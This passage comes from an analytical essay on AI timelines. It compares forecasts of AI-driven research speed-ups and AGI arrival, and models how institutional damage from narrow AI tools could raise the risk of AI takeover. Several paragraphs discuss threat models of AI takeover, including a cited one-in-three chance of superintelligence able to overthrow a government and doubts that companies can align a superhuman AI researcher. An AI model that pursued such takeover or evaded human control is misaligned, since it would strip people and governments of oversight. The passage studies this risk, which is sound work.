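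Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

Experts on a forecasting panel expected a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world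 events, gave a median of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The panel used a demanding definition, which required a commercially available system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave an intermediate forecast, with around a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent.

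Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to find ways of using the same computers much more efficiently, which would produce better AI researchers, who would then find further improvements. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely within three years.

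A simple calculation shows how much these dates matter. Suppose narrow tools have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing an irreversible collapse in 2027, and this risk rises by 0.01 percentage points each year as the damage builds up. Suppose also that general AI ends this process when it arrives.

| Forecast | Years of build-up, starting in 2027 | Total risk of collapse from narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
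| Lifland and colleagues, 2027 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Erdil's median, 2040 | 14 | About 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts' median, 2050 | 24 | About 3% |

The wait until 2050 is 24 times as long as the wait until the end of 2027, but the total risk is about 300 times as high because later years are more dangerous. Someone who thought general AI was equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2050 would put the risk at about 1.5 per cent, almost all of it from the later date. A person can therefore take short timelines seriously and still worry about narrow tools, but mainly because general AI might take decades.

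The three forecasts in the table describe different achievements, so part of the gap between them is a matter of definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the definition made a large difference. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Different wordings of the same definition can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

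Slow damage from narrow AI may continue after general AI arrives. If general AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, benefit offices could still be using today's scoring tools long after a laboratory has built something far more capable. General systems can also add to the damage. The calculation starts in 2027, but feeds and welfare software have been in use for years, and any damage they have already done would raise the risk in every row.

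Recent experience gives some reason to lean towards earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters did worse, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute panel made a similar mistake. In spring 2026 it predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

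But people who underestimated AI over 18 months could still be right about 2050, because the last jobs to automate may be much harder than the first. The 2027 forecast moved a long way in three months and could move back. It also relies heavily on data from one company. METR thought Anthropic's true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the share due to AI was a guess.

Earlier arrival probably makes takeover more likely too, because it leaves less time to make general AI safe. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. In his latest warning, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Short timelines also leave narrow harms less time to accumulate, which shifts the balance further towards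 takeover.

### How damaged institutions could make takeover likelier

So far the comparison has treated the pathways as separate, but damage on one could increase the danger on the other. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 per cent if institutions are sound and 15 per cent if they are damaged, and there is a 40 per cent chance of damage. The total risk of takeover is

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 15%) = 6% + 6% = 12%.

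If institutions were certain to stay sound, the risk would be 10 per cent. The chance that they are damaged adds 2 percentage points, a sixth of the 12 per cent total. More generally, if s is the risk with sound institutions, b the risk with damaged ones and d the chance of damage, the extra risk is d(b − s).

In this example, institutional damage matters more as a risk factor than as a direct cause of collapse. Given the same 40 per cent chance of damage and the earlier 1 per cent chance that it is irreversible, the probability of direct collapse is 0.4 per cent. Ignoring narrow tools because they are unlikely to end civilisation themselves would therefore miss most of their contribution to the risk.

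The 2 points don't belong to either pathway alone, since preventing the institutional damage or never building the general AI would remove them.

Damaged institutions could plausibly raise the risk. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause together and governments to reach an international agreement. This would require someone who can check that every company has stopped, and governments that can negotiate, pass laws and persuade citizens to accept the drawbacks. All of this becomes harder if feeds have made compromise politically dangerous, or if officials have lost the public's trust through scandals such as Robodebt. Erdil and Kokotajlo have different timelines, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

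However, nobody has measured how much institutional damage would change the risk of takeover, and damage could even lower it. A financial crisis might cut investment in AI, or public anger over a scandal might produce strict laws. If damage lowered the takeover risk from 10 to 8 per cent, a 40 per cent chance of damage would reduce the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. Damage still seems more likely to raise the risk, since careful regulation usually depends on capable regulators.

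Narrow AI also cannot be blamed for all the damage, since political polarisation and harsh welfare laws are older than ranked feeds and scoring tools. If the chance of serious institutional damage were still 30 per cent without narrow AI, narrow AI would account for only 10 of the 40 percentage points, and its contribution to takeover risk would fall from 2 points to 0.5.

A shared cause of institutional damage and AI takeover could also mislead people. Intense competition between countries might both weaken institutions and encourage companies to take risks with general AI. Takeover would then be more common in worlds with damaged institutions, but repairing the institutions without reducing the competition might do little to prevent takeover.

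Timelines affect this interaction and direct collapse differently. If general AI arrives in 2027, damage that narrow tools might do in the 2040s is irrelevant, but damage they have already done could still weaken the response. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, institutions would have to prepare much faster than usual and might not be ready in time.

The date also determines which repairs are worth making. In the same example, suppose a reform programme took ten years and then prevented all the extra risk from institutional damage. It would remove the full 2 points if general AI arrived in 2050 and nothing if it arrived in 2027, so with even odds between those dates, the expected benefit would be 1 point. A government that takes short timelines seriously therefore has reason to start with repairs it can finish within months, such as filling vacant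 posts at a regulator or agreeing an emergency channel with a rival state.
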